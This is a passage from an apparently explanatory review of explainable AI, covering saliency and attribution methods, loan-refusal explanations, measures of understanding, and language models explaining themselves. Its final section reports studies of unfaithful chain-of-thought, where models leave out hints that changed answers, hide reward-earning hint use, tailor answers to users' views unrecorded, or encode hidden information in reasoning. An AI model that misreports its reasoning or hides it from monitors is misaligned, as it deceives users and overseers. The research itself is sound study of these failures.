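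Plain gradient maps, which show how much a tiny change in each pixel would affect the output, passed the test of changing when the network's weights were randomized. So did maps from a method called GradCAM. Guided backpropagation, which ignores negative signals on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without using a trained model.

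For two other methods, including the popular integrated gradients, randomizing the network's weights soon made the positive and negative values on the maps unrelated to the originals, but the outline of the bird in one picture was still visible. Someone judging by eye could have mistaken a random network's map for a real explanation.

Later work weakened the conclusions about particular methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of such checks depend on the images. If a picture contains one object on a blank background, a map of almost any network will highlight that object, because there is nothing else to highlight. The researchers therefore made pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Plain and guided backpropagation both highlighted the right object and gave visibly different maps for a random network.

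Adebayo and colleagues' case against guided backpropagation is therefore weaker than it first appeared, but their warning about judging maps by eye still holds. A method can also pass such a test and still give wrong explanations. If a tool multiplied every Shapley value for the loan model by −1, its output would still change with the formula, but every applicant would receive the opposite of the correct explanation.

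### When methods disagree

People who use several explanation methods on the same prediction often get conflicting explanations. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had run into this. One had seen a past bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another. Nearly all of them said that the numbers from different methods weren't directly comparable, but still expected the methods to agree on which features mattered most and in which direction.

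Krishna and colleagues then compared six attribution methods on four datasets and found that agreement varied widely. For news articles, most pairs of methods gave fewer than a tenth of the top words the same rank. For images, LIME and Kernel SHAP ranked patches very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90, but the pixel rankings from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, another gradient method, were almost uncorrelated (0.001). The methods also tended to disagree more about a neural network than about a simpler model of the same data.

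In a follow-up study, the researchers showed people conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

This disagreement is worrying, but it doesn't by itself show that any of the methods is wrong. The three rows for our applicant differ in every number, yet each is a correct answer to a different question. The danger is that users don't know which question a tool answers, so they treat the conflict as a matter of taste.

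More recent work tries to find where methods agree. Herbinger and colleagues trace disagreement to interactions between features and dependence among them. Their program divides the data into groups in which these effects are small. For the loan model, it could separate applicants with low debt from those with high debt. Every method in the table then gives a steady income 60 points in the first group and 30 in the second. These two figures are clearer than any single average, but because debt is now the same for everyone in a group, the new explanation no longer gives it a share of the score.

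Explanations can differ between models as well as between methods. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that made the same prediction, across 20 datasets. In 76.8% of pairs, the models' three most important features were not all the same, and in 8% they had none in common. For example, one model's explanation might list sex while the other's does not. Such differences are expected from the Rashomon effect and are not a failure of extraction.

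### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Some problems with feature attribution are unavoidable. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. In a complete method, the features' shares add up to the difference between the model's output and the average output for the baseline. In a linear method, if the model simply adds up separate effects of the features, each feature's share depends only on its own effect.

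Suppose a user wants to know whether a slightly higher value of some feature would raise or lower the output. Bilodeau and colleagues treat this as a test between two hypotheses. Specificity is the worst-case chance of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the worst-case chance of accepting the second when that is true. For any test that uses only a complete and linear attribution,

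specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit. In the worst case, then, the attribution is no better than guessing.

For example, suppose a bank scores people only on income, and two possible models both give 20 points for no income and 50 points for an income of €40,000. Completeness requires the attribution to income to be 30 points in both cases. But one model's score may be rising at €40,000 while the other's has peaked at €35,000 and is falling. A small raise would then help the applicant under one model and hurt them under the other, even though the attributions are identical.

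The theorem assumes that the feature can vary around the case in question and that the baseline includes values outside that neighbourhood. It also assumes that the family of possible models is rich enough to combine any local behaviour with a variety of simple behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size are rich enough. The loan model doesn't meet the conditions, since its inputs take only two values and its formula is fixed.

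The theorem is narrower than Sarpong and Commey's summary that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. It covers complete and linear methods when people use them to infer how a model responds to changes near an input. It doesn't apply to linear models, for which most methods give the right answer, or to very small changes if the user looks at the gradient, which measures the model's response to such changes.

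Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at typical cases, because a worst-case result might not matter much in practice. For one very simple family of curves, they proved that a complete and linear attribution has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time. They then trained networks on eight standard datasets and tested whether attributions could be used to identify which direction of change would raise the output, or which features the model was sensitive to. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. The networks were small by current standards, so the experiments don't show how often attributions mislead people about today's largest models.

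Grouping features avoids some of these problems. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result, that standard attributions fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It also proves a positive result for attributions to groups. Similarly, if the analyst treats income and debt in the loan model as one item, that item is worth 60 points whether the analyst adds it, removes it or calculates its Shapley value. The value stays the same because the 60 points are no longer divided between income and debt.

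### Asking a narrow question

Defenders of attribution can reply that many of these failures come from using the answer to one question as the answer to another. SHAP divides a total among the features, and it does so correctly by its own rules. But users do go on to infer from a feature's Shapley value how changing that feature would affect the outcome. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials which concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on how long patients survived. In the loan model, the applicant's credit history has a Shapley value of exactly zero, yet a longer history would raise the score from 80 to 90.

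An analyst who wants to know the effect of a change can usually make the change and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that enough runs will reveal whether a model is sensitive to a feature, provided there is a limit on how fast its output can change. In one example, checking ten pixels where a watermark might appear takes about 20,000 runs. The test never flags a model that doesn't respond to the watermark, and it catches more than 90% of those that do. The number of runs needed grows very quickly with the number of features, so this method works best when there are only a few features to check.

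A method with serious general faults can still be good enough for a limited purpose. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The classifier labeled about 94% of the test posts correctly, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which have nothing to do with either subject. That word appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism category. Researchers could conclude that the classifier needed better training data without knowing the word's exact share of the prediction, and they could confirm the problem by counting words.

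Adebayo and colleagues likewise recommend rejecting a method only when the things it ignores matter for the task. For example, an edge detector is useful for finding edges but not for debugging a classifier. The bank could answer our applicant's question "How did I get 80 points?" with the Shapley values or, better, with the formula. If the applicant is thinking of borrowing more and asks whether they would still have got the loan with high debt, the bank only needs to run the model once more, which gives a score of 50 and a refusal.

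## Communicating an explanation and reaching understanding

Once the bank has decided which finding to report, someone has to explain it in a way the applicant can follow. Whether the applicant understands depends a lot on what they already know, which the bank can only estimate.

### Filling a gap in the recipient's knowledge

In the transmission model of communication, the explainer estimates what the recipient knows, works out what is missing and supplies it. In the psychologist Denis Hilton's influential version, which Miller summarises, explaining an event means closing the gap in the recipient's knowledge that made it puzzling. The explainer should therefore leave out causes the recipient already knows.

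People do seem to explain things this way. Ben Slugoski and colleagues gave participants a police report describing George, who faced an assault charge after a school fight, and the circumstances of the fight. They asked each participant to explain the assault to a partner, having told the participant that the partner knew about George, about the circumstances or about neither. Participants tended to cite unusual factors that they thought the partner didn't know. This is good evidence about how people choose what to say, but it doesn't show that listeners understand more, because the partner was a researcher playing a part.

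Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl made the idea of a gap precise. They represent a person's knowledge as the set of situations the person considers possible, and an explanation rules some of these out until the person can identify the cause. Suppose a broker knows the loan formula and that the bank refused a client, but nothing else about the client. The client could be any of six of the eight kinds of applicant. If the broker learns that the client has high debt, four kinds remain, and two of those also have an unsteady income, so debt may not have been the only obstacle. If the broker learns instead that the client has a steady income, only two kinds remain, and both have high debt, so debt must be the reason.

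The client, by contrast, knows their own income and debt but not the formula, so they need to hear that debt made the difference. Halpern and Pearl extended their theory to cover explanations like this, which describe how the model works instead of supplying facts about the case.

An explainer also has to judge whether the recipient accepts the facts. Charles Antaki and Ivan Leudar give the example "The water is hot because the central heating is on." This explains the heat to someone who knows that the water is hot, but it is an argument to someone who doubts it. Similarly, an applicant who believes they have repaid their debts will want evidence of the debt before an explanation of how it affected their score.

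Some early programs kept an explicit estimate of what the user knew. Alison Cawsey's EDGE, which explained complex principles in a dialogue, recorded the user's knowledge and level of expertise. It updated the record by asking questions and by noting when the user wanted something clarified. The evaluation was anecdotal and involved few people, so it provides little evidence of how much the record helped.

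Explainers can also be wrong about what sort of information people want. Mingels and Penders (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The experts concentrated on technical characteristics and performance figures, while the clinicians wanted to know how to use the system's output and act on it. Sixteen interviews can't show how common this mismatch is, but where it exists, clearer wording won't fix it, because the experts would still be describing something other than what the clinicians want to know.

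### Grice's maxims and two refusal letters

The philosopher Paul Grice described four groups of rules, or maxims, that people expect each other to follow in cooperative conversation. Hilton argued that explanations should follow them too. For example, the applicant with a steady income, high debt and a long credit history, who scored 60, could receive either of two letters.

The good letter reads: "Our records show that your debt is high. With low debt, you would have got the loan."

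The bad letter reads: "Your score comprised a base of 20, 30 for income and 10 for credit history, with a null conjunctive term. We never lend to people with unsteady incomes. People with high debt usually fail to repay."

| Maxim | What it requires | Good letter | Bad letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Say only what you believe and have evidence for | The bank can check both sentences against its records and the model | The bank has no evidence about repayment |
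| Quantity | Say as much as necessary and no more | It gives the one fact that separates this refusal from an approval | It itemises the score but omits what low debt would have changed |
| Relation | Be relevant | It answers "Why didn't I get the loan?" | It mentions unsteady incomes to someone with a steady one |
| Manner | Be clear, brief and orderly | It uses ordinary words | Few people know what a "null conjunctive term" is |

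The good letter still leaves out what counts as low debt. That is fine for an applicant who only wants to know the reason, but not for one who plans to reapply. To decide how much to say under the maxim of quantity, the explainer needs to know what the information is for.

The contrast case helps with both quantity and relation. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* applies this to a program that schedules hospital nurses and incurs a penalty whenever it breaks a staffing rule or ignores a nurse's preference. If someone asks about one assignment, a second program works out what would have happened without it and looks for penalties. It can then answer that removing the assignment would have left a shift short of nurses, and leave out the many rules that made no difference. This keeps answers short and relevant, but it doesn't account for what the person already knows.

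Recipients also infer what the explainer has not said. Grice called this implicature, and it relies on their assuming that the speaker follows the maxims. Suppose a bank writes "We refused you because your debt is high" to an applicant who also has an unsteady income. High debt is sufficient for a refusal, so the sentence is true. But the applicant will probably assume that the bank has mentioned everything that matters, pay off the debt and be refused again because of the unsteady income. An explainer therefore has to check what recipients will infer from a sentence as well as whether it is true.

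Irrelevant details can weaken the effect of relevant ones. Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger asked people to predict the grades of a student called David, who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Adding irrelevant facts about David raised the grades people predicted for the 3-hour student and lowered those they predicted for the 31-hour student. This dilution effect disappeared in a later study when the researchers said they had picked the facts at random. People had apparently assumed that anyone who mentioned a fact had a reason to. A bank that sends a chart of every factor in the score may therefore make debt look less decisive than it was. By analogy with the later study, labelling the chart as a complete list might help, but researchers would have to test that.

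Small differences in wording also affect what an explanation implies. Bertram Malle and colleagues point out that "She went back because the key is in the house" suggests that the speaker also believes the key is there, while "because she thinks the key is in the house" leaves this open. Similarly, "Our records show that your debt is high" allows that the records may be wrong, so an applicant may be more likely to check them than if told "Your debt is high."

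Recipients also consider who is speaking. David Dodd and Jeffrey Bradshaw gave people either a bystander's or the driver's account of a car accident. People trusted the bystander more and later recalled the bystander's false presuppositions as facts, even when they had already seen the correct facts. Applicants may be similarly wary of a bank that explains its own refusal. An explanation that seems to come from a neutral tool may be more dangerous, because people could accept its mistakes more readily.

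### Constructing an explanation together

In the transmission model, the explainer decides what the recipient needs. Katharina Rohlfing and colleagues proposed instead in 2021 that both parties construct the explanation. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2023) builds on this account. It describes explaining as an interactive process in which the goal depends on both parties' aims and the situation, and the thing being explained can change along the way.

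Communicating an explanation depends on monitoring and scaffolding. Monitoring means checking, during the explanation, what the other person is following and what they have misunderstood. Both sides do it. For example, an applicant has to notice whether the bank has understood the question. Scaffolding is temporary support tailored to what the person can't yet do alone, and the explainer reduces it as the person improves.

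Suppose a loan officer tells our applicant that they would have got the loan if their debt had been low. The applicant replies, "So once I've cleared my debts, I can go freelance and apply again." The officer now knows that the applicant thinks low debt is enough, and responds with an example instead of reciting the formula. Of two people with low debt, one with a salary and one with irregular earnings, only the one with the salary would get a loan. The officer then asks what would happen if a freelancer with no debts applied, and the applicant correctly answers that the bank would refuse.

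Next, the officer gives a new case without a comparison to help. The person has a salary, low debt and a short credit history. The applicant correctly says that the bank would approve, then asks, "What if I had a two-year contract with one client? Would you count that as steady?"

The transmission model can explain most of this conversation. The remark about going freelance corrected the officer's estimate of what the applicant knew, and the officer filled the gap. The model explains the last question less well, because the aim had changed from explaining a refusal to understanding how the bank classifies income, which neither of them had planned to discuss. The loan formula can't be used to explain that classification, because it starts from an income that someone has already classified.

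The difference between the two accounts is therefore fairly small. A transmission system that updates its estimate after every reply would do most of what Rohlfing and colleagues want. It would fall short only if it used replies to judge how well the original explanation was going but never to change what it was explaining.

### What interaction adds and what it costs

Robert Hoffman's analysis of explanation systems suggests that few of them work like the conversation with the loan officer. Afroogh and colleagues report that the analysis started from 165 articles and kept only the 34 systems, published between 2019 and 2021, that produced actual explanations by machine. It sorted explanations into seven categories, which the loan model can illustrate.

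| Category | A possible example at the bank |
|---|---|
| Basic surface features | A chart that marks debt as important |
| Success instances | A customer whom the model approved and who repaid |
| Failure instances | A customer whom the model approved and who didn't repay |
| AI reasoning | The rule that combines income and debt |
| Diagnosis of failures | The model approved a customer because an outdated record showed low debt |
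| Exploration | An online form in which applicants change their details and see the new score |
| Interactive adaptation | A conversation in which the applicant's replies change what the system explains next |

According to the analysis, interactive adaptation helps people most in making sense of a system, but it was the least used. Most of the systems offered simpler kinds of support or no interaction.

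A survey of published systems is good evidence that interactive explanation is rare, but weaker evidence that interaction would help, because interactive systems may differ from the others in many other ways. A fairer test would be to give two groups the same information about the same model, let only one group ask questions, and compare what they learned.

Hoffman's findings don't support Afroogh and colleagues' conclusion that the field's basic mistake is trying to explain black boxes at all. If interactive explanations are the best category and also the least used, the more obvious response is to make post hoc explanations interactive and see whether they improve.

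Some indirect evidence supports interaction. The clinicians Mingels and Penders studied experimented with AI systems at work and developed their own practical expertise, which suggests that people learn about a system partly by trying things out. Systems that track the user's responses can also recover from misunderstandings. Johanna Moore and Cécile Paris built one that recorded the intended effect of each statement on the user. If the user still didn't understand, the program could work out which part of the explanation had failed and try another approach.

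Interaction takes time. If a bank refuses 1,000 people a week and spends ten minutes talking to each, it needs about 167 hours of staff time, whereas it can send letters automatically. A chatbot would reduce the time staff spend but not the time applicants spend, and many applicants may want only one sentence. Buschmeier and colleagues accept that a long explanation can be unnecessary or even annoying. Miller adds that people need fewer explanations as they get to know a system, so unrequested explanations may become distracting.

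It can also be hard to know when to stop explaining. The philosopher Douglas Walton proposed rules for explanatory dialogues, including one that lets the participants end the dialogue for practical reasons. Without such a rule, someone who never felt satisfied could keep asking for more explanations.

The bank also gives up some control over what it tells people. Two applicants with identical finances may ask different questions and leave with different information, which makes it harder for a regulator to check that the bank treats them equally. A system that tracks applicants' beliefs could also use them to talk applicants out of a complaint. The bank could reduce both problems by sending every applicant the same short statement of the reasons, recording any conversation that follows and letting an auditor compare the record with the model.

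### What counts as understanding

Researchers want people to understand explanations, but they define understanding in different ways, and each definition suggests a different test. On one view, a person understands a system if their mental model of it, or internal picture of how it works, lets them predict what it will do. On another, they understand it if they can act effectively. On a third, they must grasp why the system behaves as it does.

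| View of understanding | A test for a loan applicant | Good answer | How the test can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mental model that supports prediction | "Would we lend to someone with low debt and an unsteady income?" | No | Someone who always answers "no" is right about six of the eight kinds of applicant |
| The ability to act | "What should someone with high debt and an unsteady income change?" | Both | The applicant may have memorised the advice |
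| A grasp of why | "Why would low debt help you but not a person with an unsteady income?" | The bank gives the points only for the combination | The applicant may understand but be unable to put it into words |

All three tests use cases that the letter didn't mention. The philosopher Michael Scriven argued that testing people's understanding requires asking them new questions, as well as asking them to recall what they have heard. Under Walton's rules for dialogue, the explainer can examine the recipient in this way before an explanation ends, as the loan officer did with the applicant.

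Buschmeier and colleagues reduce these views to two types of understanding, each of which can be shallow or deep. Comprehension is knowing that something is the case, which a person can usually put into words. Enabledness is knowing how to do or decide something.

| | Comprehension | Enabledness |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow | Knows that high debt led to the refusal | Can follow the advice to pay off the debt |
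| Deep | Knows that low debt helps only people with a steady income, and that credit history affects scores but not decisions | Can work out what different applicants should change |

One example is a short computer program that prints the song "99 bottles", counting down by one in each verse. A learner with shallow comprehension knows that the program repeats some lines while the count is above zero. One with deeper comprehension sees how the falling count eventually ends the repetition, and may notice that the program will print "1 bottles". A learner needs only shallow enabledness to make the song start at 77, but needs deep enabledness to fix "1 bottles".

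A person can have one type without the other. Native English speakers know when to say "I am eating" instead of "I eat", but many can't state the rule. Conversely, someone may know all about spinning wheels and fibres but be unable to spin a usable thread. Psychologists call this second problem inert knowledge. An applicant who could describe the bank's rule perfectly but didn't realise that a new car loan would count as debt would have the same problem.

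Buschmeier and colleagues think such cases are fairly rare in their extreme forms, because each type of understanding usually helps the other. They suggest giving people a task and then asking how they did it. Someone who succeeds but can't explain why probably has shallower comprehension. This is sensible, but people can know more than their verbal answers show. Susan Goldin-Meadow and colleagues found that some learners who could neither solve a mathematics problem nor explain it made gestures that conveyed relevant information. These learners were more likely to benefit from further teaching.

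The distinction helps researchers decide what to measure, but it doesn't give them a scale. Buschmeier and colleagues don't define "deep" independently of the subject and the person's goal, so two studies could use the word for quite different achievements. They also acknowledge that comprehension can be observed only through what people can do, so any test of comprehension also requires some ability. Researchers can still compare performance on different tasks.

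### Feeling that one understands

The simplest way to measure understanding is to ask people whether they understand, but they often overestimate how well they do. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) called this the illusion of explanatory depth in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*. In their study, people rated how well they understood everyday devices, such as zips and flush toilets, and then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of them worked. When they rated their understanding again, their scores fell.

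The effect was much weaker for knowledge of facts, procedures and film plots, so it can't be entirely due to tests making people more modest. People seem to be especially prone to mistake familiarity with a device for knowledge of how it works.

Michael Chromik, Malin Eiband and colleagues (2021) found a similar effect with AI explanations in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* They showed people without technical training explanations of individual predictions from SHAP, a feature attribution tool. Forty people took part in moderated sessions and another 107 online. Participants used the individual explanations to form an idea of how the model behaved in general, but became less confident in their understanding when the researchers examined that understanding.

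For example, an applicant who reads the loan model's explanation, "With low debt, you would have got the loan", may feel that they understand how the bank lends. If the bank then asks whether it would lend to someone with low debt and no steady income, the applicant may say yes, or realise that they don't know. The explanation was correct, but it was about one application, and the applicant had treated it as a rule for everyone. Asking such a question tests the applicant's understanding and can show them that it is incomplete.

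Fluent AI systems may make the problem worse. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes laypeople who come away from a polished AI explanation with "an unearned sense of expertise".

Satisfaction is no better as a substitute for understanding. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) describes mixed results from earlier studies of counterfactual explanations. In some, the explanations improved people's comprehension but not their satisfaction. In another, people were more satisfied and trusting but no better at predicting what the system would do.

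Different recipients may also be satisfied by different explanations. A news report, *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), summarises a study in which physicians and people standing in for patients judged AI explanations in clinical scenarios. Both groups valued explanations that described causes and mechanisms, but the stand-ins were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual ones. Patients may care more about what could have led to a different result, but the difference in satisfaction doesn't show that the stand-ins understood counterfactual explanations better. People imagining that they are ill may also want different information from people who are.

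Explanations may be better guided by what recipients need for their decisions than by what they like. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* suggests that a doctor examining the bowel with a camera may need to know where a suspected lesion is, while a pathologist may need evidence that can be traced in the tissue. A patient needs to be told in simple words what the result is, how uncertain it is, and whether it affects their choices. The article recommends comparing people who receive only a prediction, people who also receive an explanation, and people who receive both with a statement of uncertainty. Researchers would measure comprehension and the quality of decisions separately.

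## When an AI system explains itself

Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a language model that reads each application and decides. When a refused applicant asks why, the same model writes the explanation. An auditor may then have no separate findings to compare the explanation with. Self-explanation might also have an advantage, because the model could use information about its own computation that outsiders can't get from its answers.

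However, nothing forces it to do so. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it learned which tokens to write largely from human text, which contains many reasons for refusing loans. Like the clerk who blamed a short credit history, the model could give one of these reasons just because it is common. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) argues that an architecture optimised for plausibility systematically generates coherent explanations with no basis in the real causes. This is too strong as a general rule, since some self-explanations do carry information about the model, but a model can certainly give a convincing explanation that carries none.

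### Reasoning, justifications and reports

Researchers study three kinds of self-explanation, which could be faithful for different reasons.

| Output | What could make it faithful | Why it may be plausible anyway | A typical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | The answer depends on the written steps | Human text contains arguments for almost any answer | Plant a hint and see whether the reasoning mentions it |
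| Justification written after the answer | Whatever produced the answer also shapes the justification | Human text contains stock reasons for common decisions | See whether it helps people or programs predict other answers |
| Report on an internal state | The state itself causes the report | Human text contains many descriptions of thoughts and feelings | Change the state and see whether the report changes |

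The reasoning a language model writes before its answer is often called a chain of thought. The model reads its own earlier tokens as it writes each new one, so the written steps can affect the answer. They don't always have to affect it, because the model's internal activity may already favour an answer before the first step.

A justification that a model writes after its answer can't have influenced that answer. The justification could still be faithful, because the model can use its internal activity from earlier in the text while it writes. But the model can also read the question and the answer and write the reasons that usually connect them.

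An AI system can report accurately on its internal states without examining them. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly describes itself as a transformer, the standard design for language models, but may have learned to say this in training. Lindsey therefore requires the report to depend causally on the state it describes.

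### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Miles Turpin and colleagues began the main line of tests in 2023. They gave models example questions whose correct answer was always the first option. The models then favoured the first option on new questions, but their reasoning didn't mention the pattern. Suggested answers from a supposed expert had a similar effect.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the idea to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used the same six types of hint on newer models, in four steps:

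1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as "A Stanford professor believes the answer is C."
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

If a hint makes a model switch from B to C, but its reasoning gives only chemical reasons for C, the test counts that reasoning as unfaithful. Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. They also trained models in settings where using a hint earned a reward. The models learned to use the hints, but mentioned doing so in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

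Young tested 12 models with downloadable weights on 498 questions and found 10,276 switches to a hinted answer. Young then evaluated the reasoning with two automated methods. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other accepted any reasoning that contained certain keywords, such as "professor", and sent the rest to a panel of three language models. A companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), counted how often a model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but not in the answer it showed the user.

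| Model | Acknowledged, by Claude's judgement | Acknowledged, by keywords and panel | In the reasoning but not the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% | 92.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% | 93.0% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 71.9% | 88.3% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3% | 96.0% | 94.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% | 23.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1% | 91.2% | 84.6% |
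| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% | 19.6% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 62.8% | 75.1% | 36.9% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 60.9% | 67.4% | 32.2% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 56.9% | 80.2% | 58.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3% | 66.5% | 43.7% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% | 32.6% |

These rates depend heavily on the details of the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in one study and 74.8% in the other, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. For hints that cited a professor, the two judging methods gave 53.9% and 97.3%. A model can mention a professor without stating that the professor's opinion determined its answer. None of these figures should therefore be quoted as a model's faithfulness. But by either method, every model sometimes left out a hint that appeared to have changed its answer. The rates also varied by type of hint. With Claude as the judge, models acknowledged 79.4% of hints framed as stolen answers,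 but only 35.5% of those claiming that the model had chosen the same answer before.

Young concludes from the gap between reasoning and answers that models "systematically suppress" their acknowledgement of hints. A simpler explanation may be that some models wrote short replies with few reasons of any kind, because the prompt told them to select exactly one answer. Either way, a user who sees only the reply won't learn about the hint.

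Larger and newer models have similar gaps. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues ...*, tested 15 models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.2. They asked the models for views on contested matters, such as a county's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and included evidence of which side the user favoured. This evidence was either in the user's message or in a document that a software tool returned. It was either a plain summary of the user's preference or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer it.

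Gema and colleagues looked for an explicit decision to tailor the answer, which is stricter than looking for a mention of the preference. If *F* is the share of answers that agree with the user's preference, and *V* is the share of those whose reasoning records the decision, then

unrecorded tailoring = *F* × (1 − *V*)

For example, if half of the answers agree and the reasoning records the decision in 40% of those, unrecorded tailoring is 30% of all answers. All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the preference came from a tool, and also when they had to infer it. Unrecorded tailoring was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tools than for user messages. Instructing the models to state how each source affected the answer narrowed this gap in seven models but widened it in four.

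Some of these cases may be coincidences. Every scenario appeared with a preference for each side, so a model that ignored the preference and always took the same side would match it half the time. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by dropping cases where the model took a firm side without any cue. But overall agreement was only 43% to 58%, so the model may not have tailored some answers to the preference, in which case its reasoning had no tailoring to mention.

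### When the answer needs the reasoning

Hint tests use influences that a model can easily act on without writing anything down. In a long calculation, however, each step needs the result of the one before, and a network has only a fixed number of layers before it produces the next token. The model can get around this limit by writing down intermediate results. When it needs those results to reach the answer, the written reasoning is part of the computation, and a reader can learn a lot from it.

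To test whether a model's answer depends on its stated reasoning, Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it, then checked whether the answer changed. If the answer stays the same without the second half of the reasoning, the model didn't need that half. The answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others, so faithfulness is not a fixed property of a model.

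Baker and colleagues argue that reasoning can be useful for monitoring even when it isn't completely faithful, as long as it tends to reveal behaviour that matters for safety. This is a fair reply to anyone who would discard written reasoning because of the hint tests, but it is less help to a loan applicant. A model that has to track an account through forty transactions will probably write down the balances. However, it can mark someone down for their postcode without mentioning it, even though that is what the applicant would most want to know.

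Gema and colleagues' results fit this distinction, because tailoring an answer to someone's politics doesn't require written steps. They had another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, read conversations and score how far each answer was tailored to the user. With the reasoning included, it ranked a tailored answer above an untailored one about 71% to 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The reasoning added only one or two percentage points when the preference was in the user's message, and no detectable improvement when the preference came from a tool.

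Even when a model needs its written reasoning to reach an answer, that reasoning may not mean what it appears to mean. Roger and Greenblatt showed that models can hide information in the wording of their reasoning, where a human reader would miss it. Deleting the reasoning would show that the answer depends on it, but not that the reader has understood it.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

A model can also answer correctly but give an incorrect account of how it got there. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how, it described the method schools teach, saying it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens.

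The researchers traced the circuit behind the answer and found two paths running in parallel. One estimated the sum, combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get "near 92". The other worked out the last digit, using a stored fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together the two paths gave 95. The researchers found the same parts at work in the longer conversation, so the model had not switched to the school method when the question changed.

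Nobody could have detected this mismatch from the answer alone, because the school method and the two-path method both give 95 and agree on every other sum the model gets right. Checking the account required an extraction method that didn't rely on what the model wrote about itself.

Because the circuit came from a simplified copy of the model, the researchers also tested the extracted account by intervening in the original. The same stored fact about 6 and 9 helps the model predict the year of a journal citation, which is a hidden addition problem. Replacing that fact with the one for 9 and 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998, as the account implies.

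The study describes one model, and other models may add differently. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a kind of spiral. They propose that the models add by manipulating these spirals, rather like turning the hands of a clock, and this also differs from the school method.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in human text, but it learned to add through weight adjustments that reduced its errors. Nothing in this process required the explanation to match the method. However, "How did you get that?" can also be a request to show that 95 is right, and the carrying method does show that. The reply therefore justified the answer well, even though it misdescribed the computation. The description might have been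 true if the model had written out the carrying steps before answering.

### Justifications that predict behaviour

A less demanding test is whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) applied this test to 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. For example, a model answered whether a patient had heart disease and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer for a similar patient who differed in one or two facts, both with and without seeing the explanation.

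Mayne and colleagues measured the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), a separate study that included human users, also had positive results.

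Some explanations made predictions worse. In about 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. For example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It let the car continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved.

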